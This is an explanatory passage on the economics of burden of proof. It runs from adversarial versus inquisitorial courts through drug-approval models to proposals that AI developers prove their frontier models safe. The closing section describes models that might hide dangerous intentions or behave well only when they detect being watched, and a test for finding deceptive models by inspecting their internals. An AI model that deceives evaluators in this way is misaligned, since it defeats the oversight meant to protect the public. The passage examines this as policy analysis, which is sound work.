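Hay and Spier's investigator is at a disadvantage because he starts out ignorant. Shin removed that disadvantage in 1998 by assuming that the arbitrator's own investigation leaves him, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The adversarial procedure still did better, because the arbitrator could assign the burden of proof.

In the example of 100 burn claims from the discussion of silence, users could prove 30 percent of the true claims, makers could disprove 80 percent of the false ones, and a judge who ruled against silent makers made 10 errors.

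Suppose an investigator replaces the parties and discovers the truth 55 percent of the time, the average of the two figures, whether the claim is true or false. In the other 45 of every 100 cases, he learns nothing from his failure, so he has to guess and makes 22 or 23 errors.

The judge's errors depend only on the better-informed side. If the maker's chance of having disproof rises to 90 percent and the user's chance of having proof falls to 20 percent, the average stays at 55 percent, but the judge's errors fall to 5 percent while the investigator's do not change. In the working paper, Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information, which the arbitrator's own information does not have.

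The judge's advantage over the investigator is less secure in this simplified version than in Shin's model. If each side has evidence 55 percent of the time, the judge and the investigator make the same number of errors. If only one claim in ten is true, the judge does best to rule for the maker when neither side presents evidence, and makes 7 errors to the investigator's 4 or 5. This is because the judge then relies on the user to prove true claims, and the user is worse at that than the investigator.

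The result also depends on whether the investigator's searches fail more often when the claim is true or when it is false. Suppose he works from the maker's files, so that he can disprove 80 percent of false claims but prove only 30 percent of true ones. An empty search then suggests that the claim is true, so he can draw the same inference as the judge, with the same 10 errors. The case for partisans is therefore weakest when an investigator can see what the informed party sees.

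### Paying someone to look

Both comparisons assume that people will make the effort to search. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies how to motivate people to search when the decision-maker can base their pay only on the final decision, not on how hard they looked or what they found.

Suppose a safety agency can tighten its heater standard, loosen it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to tighten it succeeds 30 percent of the time, and so does a search for reasons to loosen it. Each search costs $10,000. If both searches succeed or both fail, the agency leaves the standard alone.

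The agency can get both searches done by hiring a neutral investigator and paying him a bonus if the standard changes. The chance of a change is 30 percent with one search and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent with two, because the second search sometimes cancels the first. The second search adds only 12 points to his chance of a bonus, so he will do it only for a bonus of about $83,000. The agency then pays an average of $35,000 for work that costs $20,000.

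The agency could instead hire two advocates, one for each change, and pay each a bonus if her side wins. If both search, each wins 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of the time, so a bonus of about $48,000 is enough, and the agency pays $20,000 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second search would not raise the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, and no bonus would persuade him to do both.

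This calculation assumes that the investigator starts both searches at the same time. If he can search one side at a time, he will stop once he finds a reason to tighten the standard, because anything he finds on the other side can only cost him the bonus.

A single investigator who searches for both sides also has a motive to conceal evidence. In 9 percent of cases, both searches succeed. If he reports both results, the standard stays as it is and he earns nothing, so he hides one of them and the agency changes a standard that it should have left alone. Advocates hide evidence too, but an advocate's opponent is looking for the evidence she wants to hide, so hiding it misleads the agency only when the opponent's search fails.

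The user and the maker in a lawsuit already have the incentives this kind of contract creates, since each gains or loses with the verdict. *Advocates* therefore helps explain why a court might leave the search to them even if it could afford its own staff.

The advantage may remain when pay depends on more than the decision. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that also base pay on the information provided, and finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

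The answer depends on whether the decision-maker can commit to payments in advance. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) notes that Dewatripont and Tirole let her do so, and instead studies biased experts facing a decision-maker who makes no such promise and acts on what she believes at the end. Each expert then tends to search less when others are searching too, and the decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones.

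An expert who finds nothing, and whose silence looks suspicious, can hope that somebody else's evidence will correct the suspicion, so he has less need for evidence of his own. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find a similar effect when disclosing evidence is costly. Each side discloses less because the other may disclose, and adding a second informed party can leave the decision-maker worse off.

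### Selected evidence and unequal resources

Each party shows only the evidence that helps its case, which could mislead jurors who take that evidence at face value. Froeb and Kobayashi argued in a 1996 paper, *Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian*, that competition between the parties can correct for this. In their model, jurors start with biased beliefs and treat the selected evidence as a random sample, but they still reach the decision that full information would support as long as both sides produce evidence.

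A simple version shows why. Suppose 30 percent of a heater model's thermostats fail, and the award is $100,000 multiplied by the failure rate the jurors infer. Each side can buy and test heaters for $100 apiece. The user reports only failures, the maker reports only passes, and the jurors divide the number of failures by the total number of reported results. Each reported failure costs the user an average of $333, while each reported pass costs the maker $143 because passes are more common. In equilibrium, the user reports 63 failures and the maker reports 147 passes, so the jurors infer the correct rate of 63 ÷ 210 = 30 percent.

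To get there, each side has tested 210 heaters, and together they have spent $42,000. A neutral laboratory would expect the same 63 failures and 147 passes from 210 tests costing $21,000, and 50 tests might have been accurate enough. The economist Gordon Tullock made this kind of duplication his main complaint about adversarial trials.

The correction also fails if one side runs out of money. Suppose the user can afford only 50 tests, which yield 15 failures. The maker's best response is to run about 125 tests and report about 87 passes, so the jurors infer a failure rate of about 15 percent, half the true rate. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) gives this as the main reason to prefer an inquisitorial court. It finds that the adversarial procedure can always deliver a given level of justice at lower social cost. But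 under that procedure the parties' wealth limits what they spend on investigation, which can lead to large inequalities, whereas an inquisitorial state controls the whole budget.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an investigator who averages all his observations with a court that sees only the most favorable item from each side. The parties have better information, but the investigator is neutral, and neither procedure is always more accurate for its cost.

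The two most extreme pieces of evidence can sometimes give a better estimate than the average of all the evidence. Suppose one party shows the highest temperature at which any thermostat in a batch cut out, the other shows the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. If the temperatures are spread evenly across a fixed range, the midpoint is usually closer to the true center than the average of all the readings. If most temperatures cluster in the middle with a few far out, the average is better.

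### Exaggeration

The parties in these examples select their evidence but do not falsify it. Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, consider testimony both with and without falsification. They study a dispute about an amount, such as the user's loss, which both parties know and the arbitrator does not. In their adversarial procedure the parties decide whether to testify. In their inquisitorial procedure the arbitrator must decide whether to hear neither party, one or both, before learning anything about the amount.

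Suppose honest testimony costs $10,000 and losses follow a bell curve around $100,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000. The user testifies if her loss is above $110,000, and the maker testifies if it is below $90,000. Otherwise both stay silent and the arbitrator awards $100,000, which is within $10,000 of the actual loss. The parties therefore avoid the cost of testimony exactly when it would change the award least, which an arbitrator who must decide in advance whether to hear testimony cannot do.

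| Average cost to society of awarding $100,000 in every case | Total cost if the parties decide | Total cost if the arbitrator decides |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 (hears nobody) |
| $50,000 | $8,200 | $10,000 (hears one party) |
| $1,000,000 | $12,100 | $10,000 (hears one party) |

The adversarial procedure is better in the middle row. The parties testify too much when accuracy matters little and stay silent too often when it matters a great deal.

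Now suppose that a party can exaggerate, at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration, and that the numbers are such that a party who testifies alone on the arbitrator's orders exaggerates by $60,000, at a cost of $30,000. A user who lost $150,000 claims $210,000, and the arbitrator, who expects this, subtracts $60,000 and awards the right amount. The user cannot gain by being honest, because a claim of $150,000 would bring her only $90,000. She therefore pays $30,000 to exaggerate even though the arbitrator is not misled.

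If the arbitrator orders both parties to testify, he weights their claims equally. An extra dollar of exaggeration then moves the award by only 50 cents, so each party exaggerates half as much. The user claims $180,000, the maker claims $120,000, and the arbitrator takes the average. Exaggerating half as much costs a quarter as much, or $7,500 each. Including the basic $10,000 for each testimony, hearing both parties costs $35,000 and hearing one costs $40,000. If the basic cost were $20,000, hearing one would be cheaper, at $50,000 against $55,000. The general rule in Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* is that an arbitrator should hear both parties when the basic cost is low, one when it is moderate and none when it is high.

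In the adversarial procedure, only one party testifies, so the weight of the testimony is not halved. But that party exaggerates less than one whom the arbitrator orders to testify alone. By testifying, a user shows that her loss is at least $110,000, so a user at that threshold can tell the truth and be believed. Exaggeration grows from zero at the threshold toward $60,000 as the loss increases. Emons and Fluet conclude that when exaggeration is expensive and the basic cost of testimony is low, the inquisitorial procedure can be better no matter how much society cares about accuracy.

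A decision-maker who controls the testimony can also create a burden of proof without promising anything about the verdict. In *Strategic communication with reporting costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019), she can announce that she will not hear one of the parties. The other party then has to provide the information, and its silence tends to count against it.

For example, suppose losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $200,000, honest testimony costs $10,000, and the arbitrator refuses to hear the maker. If the user says nothing, the arbitrator awards $10,000, so the user testifies only when her loss is above $20,000. Users who stay silent therefore lost between zero and $20,000, or $10,000 on average, and the arbitrator has no reason to change the award.

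### Cross-examination

Adversarial courts try to remedy one-sided evidence by letting the other side question the witness. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Marvin Frankel, an American judge, complained that a skillful lawyer can use it to make an honest witness look like a liar.

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a lawyer who designs his questions to make the witness fail. Suppose 100 users each present an expert's report. Seventy have good claims and have shown everything. The other 30 have bad claims and are hiding a second report. If the judge cannot tell them apart, she rules for all 100 and makes 30 errors.

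The maker's lawyer wants as many users as possible to look dishonest, so he asks questions that also trip up honest ones. He can do this until half of the users who fail are honest, because beyond that point the judge would no longer rule for the maker when a user fails. Suppose 24 dishonest and 24 honest users fail. The judge then rules for the 6 dishonest users who pass and against the 24 honest ones who fail, again making 30 errors.

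Fluet and Lanzi then add redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions to repair the damage. Suppose this rescues 16 of the honest users and 6 of the dishonest ones.

| Procedure | Honest users who lose | Dishonest users who win | Total errors | Users who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Cross-examination only | 24 | 6 | 30 | 52 |
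| Cross-examination and redirect | 8 | 12 | 20 | 74 |

The values in the last column affect how much evidence parties gather. Cross-examination makes a party less likely to win with the evidence it finds, so a party that expects to be cross-examined spends less on looking for evidence. Cross-examination alone makes verdicts worse overall, because it discourages this search without reducing errors. With redirect examination, the result depends on whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of evidence.

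Questioning by the court can serve the same purpose as redirect examination, so the best adversarial procedure in this model may include an inquisitorial element. American colleges have debated such a mixture for sexual assault hearings. Under one proposal, the accused student would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would pick the most useful ones.

### Laboratory comparisons

Experiments have not settled which procedure is better. In 1972, John Thibaut and colleagues compared having one person present the facts of a case with having two people do so, one for each side. Having two presenters reduced the influence of the decision-makers' initial bias.

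Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues later tested whether each procedure brings out a hidden fact. Their participants played "Mr. Right", who deserved to win a sum of money, "Mr. Wrong", who deserved to lose it, and a referee who decided between them. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning, and the referee only listened and then decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were witnesses.

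When only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that would discredit him, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. A party who knows what to ask can investigate an opponent well, but the burned user has never seen the maker's test records and so is closer to the Mr. Right who has no clue.

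*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) used the data to test Shin's theory on the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees decided these cases more accurately than adversarial referees. Shin's theory implies the opposite when one party is better informed, because adversarial referees can hold that party's silence against it. Adversarial referees were also more likely to split the money equally, which fits the prediction in *Advocates* that competing advocates lead to moderate decisions.

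The referees may have been too trusting when a party stayed silent, as many receivers were in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, and this could explain the result on accuracy.

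## How much testing will a firm do to win approval?

Drug regulation falls between the adversarial and inquisitorial procedures. The company runs and pays for the trials, much as a party to a lawsuit gathers its own evidence, but no opponent presents evidence against it, and the regulator can demand more before deciding. The company has the burden of proof, since it can't sell the drug without approval. It gains nothing by refusing to test, unlike the heater makers who preferred not to know their scores.

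In Kaplow's model, a stricter threshold changes which cases lead to a penalty. In product approval, it also changes how much evidence exists, because a company that expects to miss the threshold will stop paying for trials.

### When to stop testing

In 1945 Abraham Wald modeled a statistician who pays for each piece of evidence and also makes the final decision. After each result, her best policy is to approve if the probability that the product is good has reached an upper bound, reject if it has fallen to a lower bound, and otherwise keep testing.

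Each patient's result changes the probability that the drug is good according to Bayes' rule. Suppose 60 percent of patients recover on a good drug and 40 percent on a bad one. Each recovery multiplies the odds that the drug is good by 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) therefore rise or fall by the same amount, about 0.41, with every patient. If the probability starts at 50 percent, eight more recoveries than failures raise the odds to about 26 to 1, or 96 percent, regardless of the order of the results.

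Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, divide the statistician's job between a company, which pays for the research, and a regulator, which decides on approval. Both start with the same estimate of the probability that the drug is good, and both see the same results. The log-odds that the drug is good drift upward if it is good and downward if it is bad, with random noise. Because evidence arrives continuously, testing can stop exactly when the log-odds reach a bound.

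Suppose the drug starts at 50 percent and the regulator approves at 95 percent. The odds have then risen from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, so the evidence must be 19 times as likely to come from a good drug as from a bad one. This is true of every run of results that ends in approval, so

chance that a bad drug wins approval ÷ chance that a good drug does = starting odds ÷ odds at approval = 1/19

The proof in Henry and Ottaviani's appendix shows that the ratio of a good drug's chance of approval to a bad drug's does not depend on when the company gives up. It does depend on the starting odds. If a drug starts with a 20 percent chance of being good, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76 to reach 95 percent, so a bad drug wins approval only 1/76 as often as a good one.

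If testing were free and the company never gave up, every good drug would eventually reach 95 percent, and so would one bad drug in 19. Out of 100 drugs, 50 of them good, the regulator would approve all the good ones and about 2.6 bad ones. No honest testing plan can get more approved on average, because at least 95 percent of approved drugs must be good, which limits approvals to 50 ÷ 0.95 = 52.6.

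### When the company gives up

Testing is not free, so the company abandons a drug whose prospects have become poor enough. If it gives up at probability s and wins approval at S, a drug that starts at probability q succeeds with probability

(q − s) ÷ (S − s)

With bounds of 20 and 95 percent, 40 of every 100 drugs succeed, of which 38 are good and 2 are bad.

The company's choice of s depends on the cost of testing. Suppose approval is worth $100 million to the company whether or not the drug is good, and $15 million of testing moves the log-odds by an average of 1 in the right direction, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. Leave out the cost of delay, which Henry and Ottaviani include. For a drug that starts at 50 percent and ends at probability p, the average cost of testing is

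$15 million × (2p − 1) × log-odds at p

because a fraction p of such drugs are good and moved in the right direction, and the rest are bad and moved in the wrong one. A company that must reach 95 percent does best to give up at about 20 percent. It then spends $23 million on average and expects $40 million from approval.

If the regulator raises its threshold to 99 percent, the company gives up at about 30 percent and wins approval for only 29 drugs in 100. The stricter rule keeps out one or two bad drugs and nine good ones. Some of those nine miss approval because the company no longer finds it worthwhile to keep testing after a few bad results.

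### Who can commit to what

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the public gains $100 million from a good drug and loses $400 million from a bad one. A regulator that represents only the public breaks even on approving a drug that is 80 percent likely to be good. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements.

In the first, called informer authority, the company can apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no. The company stops testing as soon as the probability reaches 80 percent, because from that point on the regulator would rather approve than reject. The public gains nothing on average from these approvals, since the harm from the bad drugs cancels the benefit of the good ones.

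In the second case, nobody can commit. The regulator can always call the evidence promising and ask for another trial, and its only loss is the delay. It therefore holds out for a higher standard, and the company, expecting this, gives up sooner. In the example, where delay does no harm, the regulator would always want more evidence, so the company would never start testing a drug at 50 percent.

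In the third case, the regulator announces a threshold in advance and keeps to it. It sets the threshold lower than it would without this commitment, because a lower threshold gives the company a reason to keep testing after bad results. Both sides do better as a result.

The table compares these arrangements with one in which a single planner, like Wald's statistician, controls everything and counts the company's profits, the public's gains and the cost of testing. It uses the example's numbers, first with testing at $15 million per unit of log-odds and then at $30 million.

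| Testing cost per unit | Arrangement | Approval at | Company gives up at | Approved per 100 | Public's average gain | Company's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Single planner | 94% | 10% | 47 | $33 million | $17 million | $50 million |
| $15 million | Company has authority | 80% | 12% | 56 | $0 | $39 million | $39 million |
| $15 million | Regulator commits | 97% | 23% | 37 | $31 million | $12 million | $43 million |
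| $30 million | Single planner | 88% | 22% | 43 | $16 million | $12 million | $28 million |
| $30 million | Company has authority | 80% | 23% | 48 | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
| $30 million | Regulator commits | 91% | 34% | 28 | $16 million | $7 million | $23 million |

The total is larger if the regulator commits when testing is cheap, but larger if the company has authority when testing costs twice as much. Henry and Ottaviani prove that company authority is better whenever testing is expensive enough, and that it is best whatever testing costs if the losses from delay are large enough.

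Under every arrangement, the company gives up on research too early because it ignores what the public would gain from more of it, and it gives up even earlier when the approval threshold is stricter. The regulator ignores the company's costs and profits, so it may demand more evidence than is worth collecting. Both problems are smallest when the company has authority. But if research and delay cost nothing, company authority is the worst of the three arrangements, because the regulator could otherwise get complete information for free.

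This result depends on counting a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of patient benefit. The public gains nothing from company authority in either half of the table. Someone who cares only about patients would always prefer a regulator that commits.

Henry and Ottaviani match the three arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council that could refuse to endorse a drug but could not ask its maker for more research. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which gradually gained the power to demand more research. A 1962 law, passed after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, let the agency set standards before trials begin. In the model, this last change helps companies as well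 as patients, because the regulator commits to a more lenient threshold and companies win approval more often. The match is loose, since the changes were driven by public anger at particular disasters and not by a calculation about research incentives.

A regulator that promises to approve at 97 percent must also keep that promise when the evidence reaches 97 percent, even though it would then prefer one more trial. Henry and Ottaviani assume that the regulator promises a single fixed threshold. They report that Andrew McClellan, in a 2017 paper, found a better policy if the promise can depend on past results. Under this policy, the regulator lowers the threshold when bad news would otherwise make the company quit, but never below the point where approval would harm the public on average.

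### When companies test too much

So far the regulator has ignored the cost of trials. If it counts that cost, it may want to discourage research. Trials use up money and enroll patients who could have joined other studies, and a company whose drug would be profitable if approved will run them even when success is unlikely. Henry and Ottaviani cite a 2017 newspaper report that about 1,000 immunotherapy trials were competing for too few cancer patients.

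When the price of the drug is high, such a regulator should promise a stricter threshold than it would choose if it could not commit in advance. If the drug looks bad enough at the start, the threshold should be so high that the company never begins testing. The FDA can block human trials more directly, because companies must show it early evidence, including animal tests, before they try a drug on people. Of 1,410 applications it received in 2013, it put 8.9 percent on hold and later allowed about half of those to proceed.

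### Hidden results

The company in these examples can't conceal a bad trial. Henry and Ottaviani point out that the outcome would be the same if only the company saw the results, as long as it could prove the ones it disclosed and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. If a company has run trials for three years but reports only two years of results, the regulator can infer that the other year went badly. The same reasoning applied to the heater makers who stayed silent when everybody knew they had a score.

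The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know how much testing took place. Suppose a useless drug passes a trial 5 percent of the time and a good one 80 percent. One successful trial has a likelihood ratio of 16, so it raises the probability that a drug is good from 50 to 94 percent. Now suppose the company secretly runs ten trials and reports only the best. At least one trial will succeed for 40 percent of useless drugs and nearly all good ones, so the likelihood ratio falls to 2.5 and the probability should rise only to 71 percent. A regulator that takes the report at face value will approve too many useless drugs. If it suspects hidden trials, it will discount every report, including those of companies that ran a single trial. Requiring companies to register trials before they start would let the regulator know how many they ran.

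### Withdrawal and liability after approval

Approval need not be final, since doctors and patients learn more about a drug once it is on sale. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add a second stage in which sales continue to produce evidence, and the company or the regulator can withdraw the product if that evidence becomes unfavorable. The planner now has a third bound, for withdrawal. Without regulation, the company would sell immediately and never withdraw, because it earns the same from a good product as from a bad one.

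Liability can correct this by making the company pay for all the harm done by a bad product, provided the company also receives the whole benefit of a good one. Usually others benefit too. Suppose a good drug is worth $100 million a year to society, of which the company earns $40 million. A bad one also earns the company $40 million but costs patients $240 million, a net loss to society of $200 million.

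If the company has to pay the full $240 million, it gains $40 million a year from a good drug and loses $200 million a year on a bad one. The ratio of gains to losses is 1 to 2 for society but 1 to 5 for the company, so the company withdraws drugs too early. If it pays only $120 million, it loses $80 million a year on a bad drug, so its ratio matches society's and it withdraws drugs at the right time. But it receives only 40 percent of the benefit of finding a good drug and still pays the whole cost of the research, so it gives up on testing too early. It also starts selling too early, because finding out whether the drug is good is worth less to it than to society.

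The best payment is always below the full harm. Whether it should be above or below $120 million depends on the drug's initial prospects. For an unpromising drug, the priority is to encourage research, which a smaller payment does. For a promising one, a larger payment keeps the company from launching too soon.

Henry and colleagues find that a rule ordering withdrawal on the same evidence encourages more research than liability does, because the company keeps what it earned before the withdrawal. If the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal, the company's share of the benefit determines what else is needed:

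- If others receive little of the benefit, the company tests too much, because it collects most of the gain from a good product and doesn't pay for the harm from a bad one. The regulator should set the ideal bounds for approval and withdrawal and use liability to discourage the extra testing.
- If others receive much of the benefit, the company tests too little. The regulator should then drop liability altogether and make both bounds more lenient than the ideal.

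This bears on whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits, a protection American lawyers call preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8 to 1 that federal approval shielded the maker of a medical device from such lawsuits. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held 6 to 3 that approval of a drug's label did not shield its maker. According to Henry and colleagues, protection makes sense only for products whose benefits go largely to people other than the seller. These could include vaccines, and they note that several governments protected makers of COVID-19 vaccines from lawsuits.

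Henry and colleagues also claim that their model explains why regulators tend to be lenient when they approve products in advance. Aircraft fit this fairly well. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers certify many of their own components, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX within 394 days of its first flight, but crashes bring large lawsuits. Drugs fit less well, since they take about twelve years to get from laboratory tests to approval. Henry and colleagues count drug regulation as lenient because the FDA finds it hard to monitor drugs already on sale, and they suggest that research subsidies make strict approval affordable. The model can be interpreted so flexibly that few industries could count as evidence against it.

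The model also assumes that harm builds up gradually and stops when the product is withdrawn. If a single accident does all the damage, the threat of liability can still make the company careful beforehand, but gives it no reason to withdraw the product afterward. Withdrawal itself can also be costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are expensive to undo, such as mergers, and ask when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision.

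### Keeping out companies that know their product is useless

Henry and Ottaviani's company knows no more than the regulator when it starts. Often it does know more, perhaps from early experiments that it never published. The regulator then wants a rule that makes trials unprofitable for companies that expect their product to fail. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, finds a simple one. The chance that a useless product passes should equal

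cost of the trial ÷ company's benefit from approval

Suppose a trial costs $60 million and approval is worth $400 million. A company that knows its drug is useless expects to earn

chance of passing by luck × $400 million − $60 million

A company that knows its drug is useless expects to profit from a trial only if the drug's chance of passing is higher than the ratio of the trial's cost to the profit from approval. Tetenov estimates this ratio at around 15 percent for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before approval. At that ratio, if the regulator uses a test that useless drugs pass no more than 15 percent of the time, the company has no reason to run the trial.

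Researchers commonly use a 5 percent limit for every product. By Tetenov's reasoning, that is stricter than necessary for the drug in the example and too lenient for a drug worth $3 billion. With a 5 percent chance of approval, a useless version of the second drug would earn $150 million on average, well above the cost of the trial, so the limit for that drug should be 2 percent.

An earlier version, *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (Tetenov 2012), lists the three assumptions the rule rests on. The company gains from approval even if the product does harm, it knows something about the product's quality that the regulator doesn't, and it must pay for the data before it sees the result. The rule would fail if the company could get the data for free or make someone else pay for it.

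The 15 percent limit keeps out companies that know their drug is useless, but not those that think it has a slim chance. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, emphasize that a lower standard of evidence brings in more trials of products that are less likely to work. Suppose good drugs pass the 5 percent test 80 percent of the time and the 15 percent test 90 percent of the time. A company will run a trial if

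[chance the drug is good × chance a good drug passes + chance it is useless × chance a useless drug passes] × $400 million > $60 million

Under the 5 percent test, companies run a trial only if they think the drug has at least a 13 percent chance of being effective. Even if every company were at that minimum, 29 percent of approved drugs would be useless. Under the 15 percent test, companies run a trial however small they think that chance is. If every company gave its drug a 10 percent chance, none would run trials under the 5 percent test, but all would under the 15 percent test, and 60 percent of approved drugs would be useless. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much good the effective drugs do and how much harm the useless ones do, which the ratio of trial cost to profit does not measure.

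The regulator usually can't calculate these percentages, because it doesn't know the companies' own estimates. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) shows that the regulator can draw conclusions about the share of mistaken approvals only if a company's decision to run a trial reveals something about those estimates. In the example, the 5 percent test meets this condition and the 15 percent test doesn't. Under the 5 percent test, a company that pays for a trial must believe its chances are at least 13 percent.

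### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Tetenov's rule also requires the regulator to know how much approval is worth, and a company would prefer to understate it. If approval is worth $2 billion but the regulator believes it is worth $400 million, the regulator will allow a 15 percent chance of approving a useless drug. A company with a useless drug will then bring in $300 million on average from a trial that costs $60 million.

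Bates and colleagues avoid this by making the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. The regulator can limit how widely the company may sell the drug, and so how much it can earn. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains the method using e-values, scores calculated from the trial data so that a useless drug scores no more than 1 on average. If the company may earn at most the cost of its trial multiplied by the score, a company with a placebo cannot expect a profit, and would know this in advance.

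For example, suppose 10 percent of useless drugs produce a promising result in a $60 million trial and 1 percent produce a decisive one. The regulator scores a promising result as 4, a decisive one as 60 and anything else as 0, so a useless drug scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.01 × 60 = 1 on average. The company may earn up to $60 million times the score, which is $240 million after a promising result and $3.6 billion after a decisive one. A useless drug therefore earns it at most $60 million on average, which is what the trial cost. A good drug with a 40 percent chance of a promising result and a 30 percent chance of a decisive one would earn it almost $1.2 billion on average if the market were large enough.

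A pass-or-fail test is the simplest case. With a 15 percent chance of error, a pass scores 1 ÷ 0.15 and a fail scores 0, so the company may earn up to $60 million ÷ 0.15 = $400 million if it passes. This is Tetenov's rule, except that the regulator limits the profit instead of having to estimate it.

The same reasoning applies to trials that test several claims at once. Statisticians often require stronger evidence for each claim as the number of claims grows, since one might pass by luck. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, argue that the need for stronger evidence depends on how much the extra claims cost to test. If the $60 million trial tests two uses of a drug for the price of one, and approval for each is worth $400 million, the limit for each should be 7.5 percent. If the second use costs another $60 million to test, both limits can stay at 15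 percent.

Later work lets the company make more of the choices. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the regulator offers a menu of contracts, each with its own threshold, reward and trial cost, and the company picks one based on its private information. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), the company also states before the trial how large an effect it expects, and the paper looks for rules that give it no reason to exaggerate. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) considers companies that adapt their experiments as results come in, like the company in Henry and Ottaviani's model, which decides after each result whether to continue.

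When permitted earnings are a multiple of the trial's cost, the regulator has to check that cost. If the company in the example spends $60 million on the trial but reports $90 million, a useless drug earns it $90 million on average, so the trial is once again worth running.

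## Who has to prove what about the safety of AI systems today?

Some AI researchers want developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to have to convince a regulator that their systems are safe, as drug companies do. None of the laws described below goes that far. Most require developers to publish their safety practices. The European Union's new product liability directive shifts part of the burden of proof, but only in lawsuits after somebody has been hurt.

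### The demand that developers prove safety

In a 2023 post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil argued that developers should present evidence that their models are safe, and that a government body, or one the government has approved, should review it. Independent groups had begun to test new models for dangerous abilities, and Wasil had heard people say that a company should be free to release a model as long as the testers found nothing wrong with it. That puts the burden of proof on the testers, because a model is treated as safe unless they find a problem.

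One of his reasons was that releasing a dangerous system could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, while holding back a safe one would delay its benefits by years or decades. If a mistaken release is 999 times as bad as a mistaken delay, the threshold formula from the discussion of standards implies that a model should be at least 99.9 percent likely to be safe before anyone releases it.

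He also doubted that testers would find every danger, partly because a capable model might hide its intentions. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and testers catch half of the dangerous ones. A clean result then lowers the probability of danger only from 10 percent to about 5 percent. He also expected developers to have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside auditors, so the maxim on special access applies here too.

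Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, turned this demand into a proposal for regulators. A regulator would list categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and developers would have to show that their activities stay below it. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. Their precedents include nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Unlike the reactor figure, the AI figures have no time period, so a regulator would have to decide whether they apply per model, per company or per year.

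The paper groups technical evidence by where it comes from: the model's outputs, its internal workings and the way developers trained it. Evidence about internal workings matters most when a model behaves well only if it detects that it is being watched. In one proposed test, a developer receives 100 models that act alike and has to find the deceptive ones by inspecting their internals, without being told how many there are. Regulators could also ask about the company itself, including its protection against theft and its emergency plans.

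### Is the demand a ban?

Some readers of Wasil's post objected that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so the rule would ban AI development if regulators enforced it as written and might have little to do with safety if they enforced it loosely. Under loose enforcement, for example, developers might have to submit thousands of pages that only companies with compliance departments can write, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a slur. The objection is a version of Bull and Watson's point that a burden of proof separates true claims from false ones only if a true claim leaves evidence.

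Wasil had conceded part of this in a footnote to the post, writing that there were no concrete answers yet about what evidence would be enough. He thought companies should develop the tests and everyone should err on the side of caution until they do. Supporters of the proposal added that regulators could accept several kinds of evidence. For example, a developer might explain why its training method doesn't produce deceptive models, which could be easier than catching a deceptive model by testing it. Another reader preferred the term "burden of evidence", under which a developer might report how hard it had tried to make the model misbehave and what it had found.

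The disagreement is mostly about the standard of proof. Any developer can come forward with evidence today, so a burden of production alone is not a ban. The thresholds in *Affirmative safety* are another matter. Take the much narrower claim that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. To be 95 percent confident of that from testing alone, a developer would need about 300,000 test conversations in a row without a failure, because

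(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 5 percent

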